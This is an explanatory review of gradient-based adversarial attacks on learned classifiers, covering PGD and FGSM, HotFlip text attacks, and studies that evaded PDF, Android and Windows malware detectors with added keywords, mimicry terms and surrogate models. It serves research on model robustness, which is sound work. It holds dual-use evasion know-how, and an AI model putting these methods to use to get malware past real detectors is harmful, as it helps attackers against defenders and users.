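# Gradient-based adversarial attacks: how attackers generate, test and refine inputs that fool learned models

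## How a gradient attack works: generate, test, refine

A gradient-based adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. The attacker measures how strongly the model's output responds to each part of the input, shifts the input in the direction that raises the model's error fastest, checks whether the answer is now wrong, and tries again if it is not. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), includes the best-known case. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After Ian Goodfellow and colleagues add a faint pattern that looks like noise, it labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence.

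*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on learned models back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past simple linear filters. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy with independently discovering gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio's group wanted to evade malware and spam detectors. Szegedy's group wanted to see what neural networks respond to, and found that almost imperceptible changes to an image could change a network's answer, though they had expected it to take visible ones.

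All the attacks described here, including those by both groups, target models that have already finished training. Corrupting the training data is a separate type of attack called poisoning.

### The model, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities or keyword counts, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

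A loss L(x, y) measures the quality of that answer as a single number, given the correct label y. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 yields about 2.30. Attackers need this number because they want a wrong label, but whether the label is wrong jumps from "no" to "yes" without a useful slope. The loss has a slope nearly everywhere, provided the model is differentiable, meaning that derivatives describe how its output responds to small changes.

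An attacker holds the model's weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the same loss. The attacker therefore needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry per input feature. An entry's sign shows whether increasing or decreasing that feature raises the loss, and its size shows how much the loss responds to a small change.

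Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients for training, also computes this gradient. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through a small function, y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at the point (2, 5). A forward pass computes the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), then combines them to get y = 11.652. A backward pass then starts from the output and applies the chain rule to each operation in reverse order. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 0.5 from the logarithm plus 5 from the product, or 5.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 from the product plus −0.284 from the sine term, or 1.716. One backward pass computes both derivatives, and one would still be enough if the function had a million inputs.

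That last property makes the attack practical. According to the survey, computing a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts it at about four to five times. An alternative is to change each input slightly, one at a time, and measure the effect on the output. On a test function with 50 variables, this took almost 29 times as long as one evaluation in the survey's timings, while backpropagation took roughly twice as long as one evaluation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, which makes changing them one at a time impractical.

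An attack step takes less compute than a training step because the attacker doesn't need the gradients of the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts a training step as about three forward passes and an attack step as about two. A thousand attack steps on one image therefore take very little compute compared with training the model. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes a procedure that obtains the input gradient during training with almost no extra compute, by taking it from the same backward pass as the weight gradients.

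### Two ways to pose the problem

Attackers want a large error and a small perturbation, and the two wishes conflict. One way out is to fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, and look for the greatest error within it. Writing δ for the perturbation, the fixed-budget problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The other way is to insist on an error and look for the smallest perturbation that brings it about. With C(x) for the label that the model assigns, the minimum-norm problem is:

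minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The condition on the label is hard to optimise because the label has no gradient. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by minimising a weighted sum, c·‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t), where t is the wrong label the attacker wants. They repeated the search with different values of c until they found the closest adversarial example.

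The better form depends on whether the goal is to represent a real attacker or to measure a model's robustness. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A real attacker who may change an input by some amount will use all of it to make the error as reliable as possible, whereas a minimal perturbation leaves the input barely across the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. For measuring robustness, the minimum-norm form has an advantage. Once evaluators know the smallest successful perturbation for each test input, they can compute robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, for every perturbation budget at once.

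The condition 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 keeps the result a valid input, here an image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker can also freeze chosen pixels by setting their lower and upper limits to their current values, for example to alter an object without changing the background. In malware detection, the limits may allow a feature to increase but never decrease, because an attacker can safely add unused code to a program but can't safely remove working code.

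The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the perturbation's size. Its general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Four versions are common, and they can rank the same two perturbations differently.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4) | Typical result on an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 | a few pixels altered, by any amount |
| ℓ1 | total absolute change | 0.7 | sparse specks, like salt and pepper |
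| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 0.5 | slight changes spread over many pixels |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | every pixel may move a little |

ℓ0 is strictly a count rather than a norm, but researchers call all four measures norms. A common ℓ∞ budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255 in each colour channel. None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, so a person may notice a change even when its measured size is small.

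An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label y with the desired label t and lowers the loss instead of raising it. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only confuse the two. Making a model label a dog as an aeroplane is harder and more damaging. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

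### The loop

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, set out a general algorithm that covers most gradient attacks. With restarts added, and written for an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget, it looks like this:

```
given: input x, label y, budget ε, step size α
best ← none
for each restart:
    x' ← x, or x plus a small random perturbation
    for each step:
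        g  ← gradient of L(x', y) with respect to x'
        x' ← x' + α · sign(g)                     (generate)
        x' ← nearest valid point within ε of x    (refine: project)
        run x' through the target or a surrogate  (test)
        if x' causes an error and beats best: best ← x'
        if progress has stalled: reduce α         (refine: step size)
        if the goal is met: stop
return best
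```

**Generate.** Near the current point the loss is approximately linear, so a small perturbation δ changes it by about g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that feature. If no feature may change by more than α, this sum is largest when every feature changes by exactly α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, so the step uses only the sign of g. With an ℓ2 limit, the best step follows the gradient, rescaled to length α. Because the linear approximation holds only near the current point, the attack takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The method also needs an informative gradient, and some defences leave the attacker without one, which is called gradient masking.

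The attacker then tests the candidate by running it through a model and checking the label, because a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong one. If the attacker cannot access the target, or the target has no usable derivative, the attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate, a local model that stands in for the target. An adversarial example made on the surrogate is said to transfer if it also fools the target, and only testing it on the target can confirm this.

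**Refine.** Projection moves a candidate outside the budget to the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid range. In the listing, projection comes before the test so that the attacker tries only permitted inputs.

The step size is harder to choose, because long steps overshoot and short ones may not get far enough. Auto-PGD, a widely used attack, sets it automatically. According to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it at preset checkpoints if too few recent steps have improved the objective or if a second test of progress fails. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends a simpler schedule as a starting point, with a step of 0.1 that is cut tenfold halfway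 through the run and again at three quarters.

When a search reaches a dead end, the attacker can restart from a random point near the original input. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from this, especially attacks on models trained to resist attack, because it widens the search. However, restarts multiply the computing time. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* recommends tuning everything else with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for more restarts.

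Stopping an attack too early can make a model look safer than it is. Pintor and colleagues cite two defences whose inventors overestimated their strength after testing them with only 7 and 10 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step form of the loop. They consider an attack unfinished if the best loss so far improved by at least 1% of its whole range over the last ten steps. They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last point on the path even when an earlier one had already fooled the model, which again made models look safer than they were. A successful attack therefore proves that the model can be fooled on that input, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness.

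### A worked example

For example, a model with two inputs might compute the score g(x) = x₁·x₂ − 1, where a positive score means class A. The attacker starts from (2, 1), which scores 1, and wants the model to stop answering "A". The attacker can change each input by at most 0.4 (the ℓ∞ budget), so x₁ must stay between 1.6 and 2.4 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.4. Each sign step has size 0.2.

The gradient of g is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 2) at the starting point. Both entries are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.2 to reduce the score. The resulting candidate, (1.8, 0.8), has a score of 1.8 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.44, so the model still outputs "A" and the attempt fails.

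At (1.8, 0.8) the gradient is (0.8, 1.8). The signs are unchanged, so both inputs go down by 0.2 again, to (1.6, 0.6). The score is now 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, and the attack succeeds. Both inputs have now moved as far as allowed. A further step would lead to (1.4, 0.4), and the projection would bring it back to (1.6, 0.6).

The example also shows that extrapolating from the gradient can be inaccurate. At the starting point the gradient entries add up to 3, so a straight-line estimate predicts a score of zero once both inputs have dropped by one third. The score there is still 0.11 because the surface curves. The true boundary along this path lies at a drop of (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, so with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.38 there would be no adversarial example to find, however many steps the attacker took.

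The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, it changes both inputs by 0.382. In ℓ2, it has length 0.483 and leads to about (1.87, 0.54), with most of the change in x₂, because the score is more sensitive to that input. In ℓ1, it lowers x₂ by 0.5 and leaves x₁ unchanged. This last perturbation is also minimal in ℓ0, since it changes only one input, but it exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

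### What the attacker knows

In the example, the attacker could see the formula. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of input features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the trained weights. An attacker who knows all four has white-box access and can compute exact input gradients. In the gray-box case, the attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the weights. The attacker can then collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it and attack the surrogate. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

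Biggio and Roli argue that even black-box attackers know what the system is for and need some idea of which changes can affect it. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program won't help it evade a detector that watches how programs behave.

The attacker's method depends on how much the outputs reveal. If the system returns scores for its classes, the attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. If it returns only the final label, the attacker has to search along the decision boundary, keeping changes that preserve the error. NIST reports that recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Even full knowledge of a model does not always provide a gradient. Decision trees, for example, split their inputs at thresholds and so have no useful gradient, and attackers usually use a differentiable surrogate instead.

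White-box access is unrealistic for many deployed systems. Researchers assume it mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Carlini and Wagner argue that it is also realistic, because an attacker can train a substitute for a hidden model and use the resulting inputs against the original. Evidence from actual crime is thin and points towards cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. The study cannot rule out gradient attacks, however, because its sample excluded any attack that left the detector confident and wrong.

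### When there are no labels

So far, an error has meant a wrong label. This works for supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with correct answers attached, because the attacker can use those labels both to calculate the loss to raise and to check whether the attack succeeded. An unsupervised model trains on data without labels. It may group similar items into clusters, compress and rebuild its input, or turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other software uses. To attack an unsupervised model, the attacker must first decide what counts as an error.

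*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) applies the same loop to encoders, which are models that produce representations, but replaces the loss with the distance between the representations of the original and altered inputs. An untargeted attack increases this distance, and a targeted one moves the altered input's representation towards that of another chosen input. At the original input the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient vanishes and the attacker has to start from a slightly perturbed point.

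Deciding when the representation has moved too far is harder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska offer several measures. One compares the movement with the distances between randomly chosen pairs of ordinary inputs. Another counts how often an altered input ends up closer to a different input than to its own original. Neither needs a label, and both adapt to the encoder, unlike a fixed distance.

Under other definitions of error, an attacker can look for a very different input that the model treats the same way as the original. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Some researchers attack it much as they would a classifier, using a change within a norm budget to raise its training loss. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, instead make the input as different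 from the original as possible while the network still reconstructs the original from it at least as well as before.

*Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that the notion of a targeted attack does not carry over well to clustering, which has no true labels or cost function to guide the attack. The attacker can still run the algorithm, note which items it groups together, and count a changed grouping as an error. A success rate against a clustering algorithm or an autoencoder therefore means little without knowing how the attacker defined an error.

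## Malicious PDF files, 2013: gradient descent against a detector and its local copy

Biggio's group tested its attack on detectors that classify PDF files as legitimate or malicious. In *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) rank PDFs as the most dangerous carrier of document-based malware from 2010 to 2014, before Office files replaced them.

A PDF file consists mainly of numbered objects that do things such as display text or run a script. Keywords that start with a slash describe what the objects do. For example, /JavaScript marks a script, and /OpenAction marks an action that runs when the user opens the file. Legitimate files use both keywords, so neither proves that a file is malicious. The detectors in the 2013 study counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, and learned from examples which counts indicate malware.

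Adding objects to a PDF is much easier than removing them. Software can update a PDF by appending new objects and a new table of object positions to the end of the file, without rebuilding it. An attacker can use this to add objects, and with them keywords. Removing an object may corrupt the file, so the attacker is limited to increasing the keyword counts that the detector takes as input.

### The objective and the descent

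Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online version of their 2013 paper, assume a detector that computes a score g(x) and flags the file if the score is above a threshold, normally zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file with keyword counts x⁰ and solves this problem:

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

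This is a fixed-budget attack with budget d_max. The distance d is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, which here equals the number of added keywords. Biggio and colleagues aim for the lowest possible score rather than one just under the threshold, because the detector's operator could catch borderline files by moving the threshold slightly.

To lower the score, the attack takes projected gradient steps of a fixed length, moving against the gradient. It stops when a step no longer lowers the objective by more than a small amount. This stopping rule does not depend on the label, so a run can end on a point that the detector still flags.

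### Gradients of three detectors

Two of the detectors are support vector machines (SVMs), which place the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of both classes. A linear SVM computes g(x) = w·x + b, so its gradient is w, and each weight is how much one more occurrence of its keyword changes the score. Because the gradient is the same everywhere, the attacker does best by adding the keyword with the most negative weight until its count reaches the upper limit, then doing the same with the next most negative.

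An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw a curved boundary. It scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is a learned positive weight, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A step against the gradient moves the input away from malicious examples and towards legitimate ones, and nearby examples usually affect the step most. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the gradient is too.

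The neural network has one hidden layer. Hidden neuron k turns a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights vₖᵢ, into a value δₖ between 0 and 1. The output neuron combines these values, with weights wₖ, into a score that also lies between 0 and 1. The chain rule gives the gradient entry for input i:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the score is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the score is 0.999. So if the network gives a malicious file a score close to 1, adding a keyword barely changes the score. Rescaling the gradient to length 1 makes the step long enough, but the score still hardly falls and the loop stops.

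### Mimicry

Plain descent can also lead away from the data. Training shapes g only where there are training examples, so its values in empty regions are more or less arbitrary. Descent may stop at a local minimum in such a region, with the score still above the threshold. If the attacker is working on a surrogate, a low score there is also a poor guide to the real target's score.

Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that estimates how densely legitimate files populate the area around x:

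minimise F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files, h sets how far each file's influence reaches, and λ sets the term's weight. The term is called the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal. The PDF experiment used λ = 500, h = 10 and at most the 50 nearest legitimate files. With n = 50, a legitimate file identical to the candidate lowers F by 10, one that differs by 10 keywords lowers it by about 3.7, and one that differs by 50 lowers it by less than 0.1. The term thus pulls the candidate towards similar legitimate files, even where g is flat.

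The combined direction is not the one that lowers g fastest, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images and an attack that turns a "3" into a "7". The score falls quickly without mimicry, but the final image only weakly resembles a 7. Adding mimicry slows the fall and produces a blend of the two digits.

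Han and Rubinstein (2017) show in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* how plain gradient descent can fail on RBF SVMs. They trained two models on the same toy data, one with γ = 100 and one with γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Descent from the same two starting points reached the first model's boundary. On the second model, the points moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it. A large γ makes each training example's influence very local, which leaves the decision function almost flat between the classes, so moving away from one class does not bring an input closer to the other. Han and Rubinstein suggest using a large γ as a defence, though it may only mask the gradient.

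### Results on PDF files

The experiment used 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 legitimate files from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into equal training and test sets, did this five times and averaged the results. They capped each keyword count at 100 and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. They then measured the false-negative rate, the share of malicious files the detector missed, as the number of keywords the attacker could add rose from 0 to 50.

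An attacker with full knowledge of the model could evade the linear SVM almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords, without using mimicry. Changing the SVM's regularisation, a setting that limits how closely it fits the training data, made no difference. The attack usually began by raising the count of one keyword, /Linearized, which marks files arranged for fast viewing on the web. The RBF SVM was harder to evade.

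The neural network at first seemed much more robust than either SVM, largely because of a weakness in the attack. For most malicious files, the descent stopped after a few steps because the score was nearly flat. When Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, evasion became much more likely. Mimicry also helped against the RBF SVM, at least at some settings, but it made the attack on the linear SVM less successful. A linear score has no flat regions to escape, so the mimicry term only used up changes the attacker was allowed to make.

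The attack most often added the keywords /Linearized, /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout. An attacker can add them by inserting comments, pages or harmless opening actions. Adding /OpenAction made the detector more likely to classify malware as legitimate because the keyword occurred mainly in legitimate files in the 2013 data, even though Maiorca and colleagues list it among the keywords that should arouse suspicion.

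Biggio and colleagues suggest training detectors to accept only files that fall in regions occupied by legitimate files. Attackers would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible when the file must also contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expect such a detector to raise more false alarms.

### Attacking a local copy

In a second, gray-box scenario, the attacker knows only the list of keywords and the type of model. The attacker runs the target on 100 files to label them, trains a surrogate of the same type, and performs gradient descent on the surrogate. This was the first gradient attack to use a surrogate classifier.

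The attack using the surrogate worked almost as well as the attack with full knowledge. Without mimicry, it was only slightly less likely to evade the target than the full-knowledge attack, even though the surrogate was trained on a fifth as many files as the target. Surrogates trained on the files' true labels instead of the target's labels gave similar results, because the target had classified nearly all of those files correctly.

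The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the surrogate's 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files and the attacker knew the exact list of keywords. Later attackers relaxed these conditions by training surrogates through repeated queries to the target.

### When features change in whole steps

Keyword counts are whole numbers, but a gradient step may add 0.3 of a keyword. Biggio and colleagues therefore pick the permitted change that aligns best with the descent direction, provided that it lowers the objective. This avoids the large number of evaluations needed to try every permitted change and keep the best.

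Suppose the gradient entries are +0.9 for /JavaScript, −0.2 for /Comment and −0.6 for /Linearized. Removing a script would lower the score fastest, but the attacker can't remove anything, so the best permitted step is to add one /Linearized keyword. The attacker then computes the gradient again.

Attackers can also let features take fractional values during the search and round them at the end. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, studied Android malware detectors whose features are either 0 or 1 and found that the rounding method can determine whether an attack succeeds. Rounding at 0.5 undoes a change from 0 to 0.3, which is a problem for attacks that make many small changes. Against an undefended network, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of two older rounding methods and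 100% with a new one.

They also designed an attack specifically for binary features and ran it against a defence called PAD-SMA. In earlier tests with 15 gradient-based attacks, the success rate had stayed below 16.55%. The new attack reached 94.56% with no limit on the number of changes. All these attacks altered only feature vectors, not the apps themselves.

### HotFlip: swapping characters in text

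Text is discrete as well, since there is nothing halfway between the letters "d" and "P". Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, apply the same idea to classifiers that read text character by character. The model represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b changes two entries, from 1 to 0 at a and from 0 to 1 at b. The estimated change in the loss J is therefore the difference between two gradient entries:

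estimated change = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap. Without the gradient, finding the best single swap in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes.

The gradient's estimate of a swap's effect can be wrong, because a swap is a large change rather than a small step. To find several changes that work well together, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a shortlist of the most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and extends them one swap at a time. An insertion or deletion shifts the characters that follow, so HotFlip treats it as a series of swaps.

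Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. In one story about the mood in Soweto, a township in South Africa, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in a text and kept a shortlist of 10 candidates. More than 90% of the attacks produced a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. When the attack needed only 50% confidence in the wrong answer, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

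Swapping whole words worked far less well, because a new word can change the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its output. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and excluded very common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Researchers have since used similar gradient estimates to choose words and word fragments in attacks on large language models.

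### Does the altered file still work?

Any grid of permitted pixel values is an image, so an attack on an image classifier is finished once it finds a feature vector that fools the model. Malware authors also need a working file that is still malicious. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) points out that an altered Windows program may have a valid format but fail to run, or run but no longer do anything malicious.

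Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to edit a PDF until its keyword counts matched the desired vector, though they reported no tests of altered files in a PDF reader. They warned that other features, such as counts of short byte sequences, are harder to turn back into files.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* that keyword counts remain a weak basis for detection. They also ran a gradient attack on two detectors that other researchers had trained to resist manipulation. The attack reduced one detector's robust accuracy to zero, while the other's remained at 94%. Liu and colleagues consider such attacks on feature vectors less realistic, but useful for measuring the worst case. For a realistic test, they started with legitimate PDFs and inserted malicious code. They then opened the resulting files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment,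 and counted only those that produced the expected network traffic.

Programs are harder to alter than documents. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, describe this difficulty as the inverse mapping problem, in which a change to the feature vector may not correspond to any change an attacker could make to a working program. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) reports that changing features directly often produces vectors that match no valid program.

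McFadden and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the malicious behaviour must survive, the file must look plausible on inspection, and the changes must withstand any processing before detection. Attackers on Android commonly transplant code from harmless apps into malware. McFadden and colleagues argue that this preserves the malware's behaviour because it only adds code.

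Tests of actual apps cast doubt on that argument. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Biggio and three of his 2013 co-authors, re-examined several published attacks. Earlier studies had mostly checked whether an altered app installed and started. Scano and colleagues also ran the original and altered apps on a phone and compared the calls each made to Android's built-in functions.

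| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code transplants, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Code transplants, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues published the transplant method in 2020. It needed repairs because the original code built only 4 of 100 apps when aimed at one detector and none when aimed at another. The study's text reports 38 working apps for the twice-repaired version, but its results table lists 32. ADE produced no usable apps from the test set, so Scano and colleagues examined files that its inventors had released. Their own method did best in a test they designed, and some of the other failures were programming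 errors rather than flaws in the approach. Even so, the figures show that an app can install normally but no longer work as intended.

Windows malware shows a similar gap between altered features and altered files. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacked detectors that record the system functions a program calls while it runs. The method uses the gradient to choose which extra calls to insert and where, and it never removes any. When the extra calls could lengthen the recorded sequence by up to 20%, 97% of the altered sequences evaded the detector. Digregorio and colleagues then modified the programs themselves and ran them again under the same limit. Only 57% or 75% of these runs evaded detection, depending on the strategy.

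One reason is that the same program may make different calls each time it runs, so changes calculated for one run may not fit the next. Another is that the attacker can't insert a calculated call if the original program doesn't have access to it. The paper's headline figure of up to 99% for real files comes from only 73 runs of a narrow group of programs. The modified malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases, and the true share may be higher, since natural variation between runs can be mistaken for damage.

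Attackers may find no usable change for some malware. *Phantomware* (2026) applied 11 attack techniques to many malware families and reported between 2 and 155 successful variants per family. Even the technique with the broadest coverage produced no successful variants for one family.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that classical gradient attacks on actual files are impossible because the step from file to features can't be reversed or differentiated. Scano and colleagues got around this by listing possible edits to an app and discarding any that prevent it from being rebuilt. They then record in a table which features each remaining edit adds or removes, including side effects. The attacker can use this table to convert the gradient for features into one for edits, apply the most useful edits and repeat.

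For a linear detector, an edit changes the score by the sum of the weights of the features it adds, minus the weights of those it removes. In one example, the edit that seems best hides one suspicious feature but adds another, leaving the score unchanged. The attacker sees this in the table and chooses a different edit that lowers the score by 0.5.

In the white-box test, the attack always evaded both detectors. It needed an average of 1.0 feature changes against a standard linear detector and 6.2 against a hardened version, no more than an attack on the feature vector alone. The attacker must know how each edit affects the features, which simple text matching can determine for these detectors. Where the exact effects are unknown, the attacker has to approximate the table of effects and, if unexpected side effects appear, try the edits one at a time.

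## One step or many: FGSM, BIM and PGD on images

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can raise or lower the value of every pixel, unlike an attacker who alters a program and has to keep it working. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest such attack on images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the pixels in a single step. Later attacks repeat the step, and defenders use both kinds of attack to train models that are harder to fool.

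### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation at the original image. With g for the input gradient and d for the number of pixel values, this is:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

FGSM is the sign step from the general attack loop, taken once with the whole budget. Each term involves only one pixel and can add at most ε|gᵢ|, which it does when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore:

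δ = ε · sign(g)

The FGSM perturbation raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is the largest increase possible within the ℓ∞ budget ε, and the attacker needs only one run of backpropagation to compute the perturbation.

On most models, this solves an approximate problem exactly. On logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it also solves the original problem exactly. The loss depends only on the score w·x + b and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the score furthest in that direction gives the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6%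 to 99%.

Suppose a linear model takes a 1,000-pixel image, weights each pixel by +0.05 or −0.05, and classifies the image as A if the total score is positive. One image scores +2. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so all 1,000 lower it by 2.5. The score is now −0.5, and the model no longer classifies the image as A.

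Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.0025 × √1,000, or about 0.08. With n pixels and weights of size m, the attacker can move the score by εmn, while random signs move it by about εm√n. The attacker's change is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 32 in this example and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

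Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several models, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. One of the models was a maxout network, whose units each compute several linear functions and output the largest value.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
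| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Without an attack, this kind of maxout network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the digits. A budget of 0.25 is large, equal to about 64 of 255 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues consider it fair because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it is not comparable with the usual 8/255.

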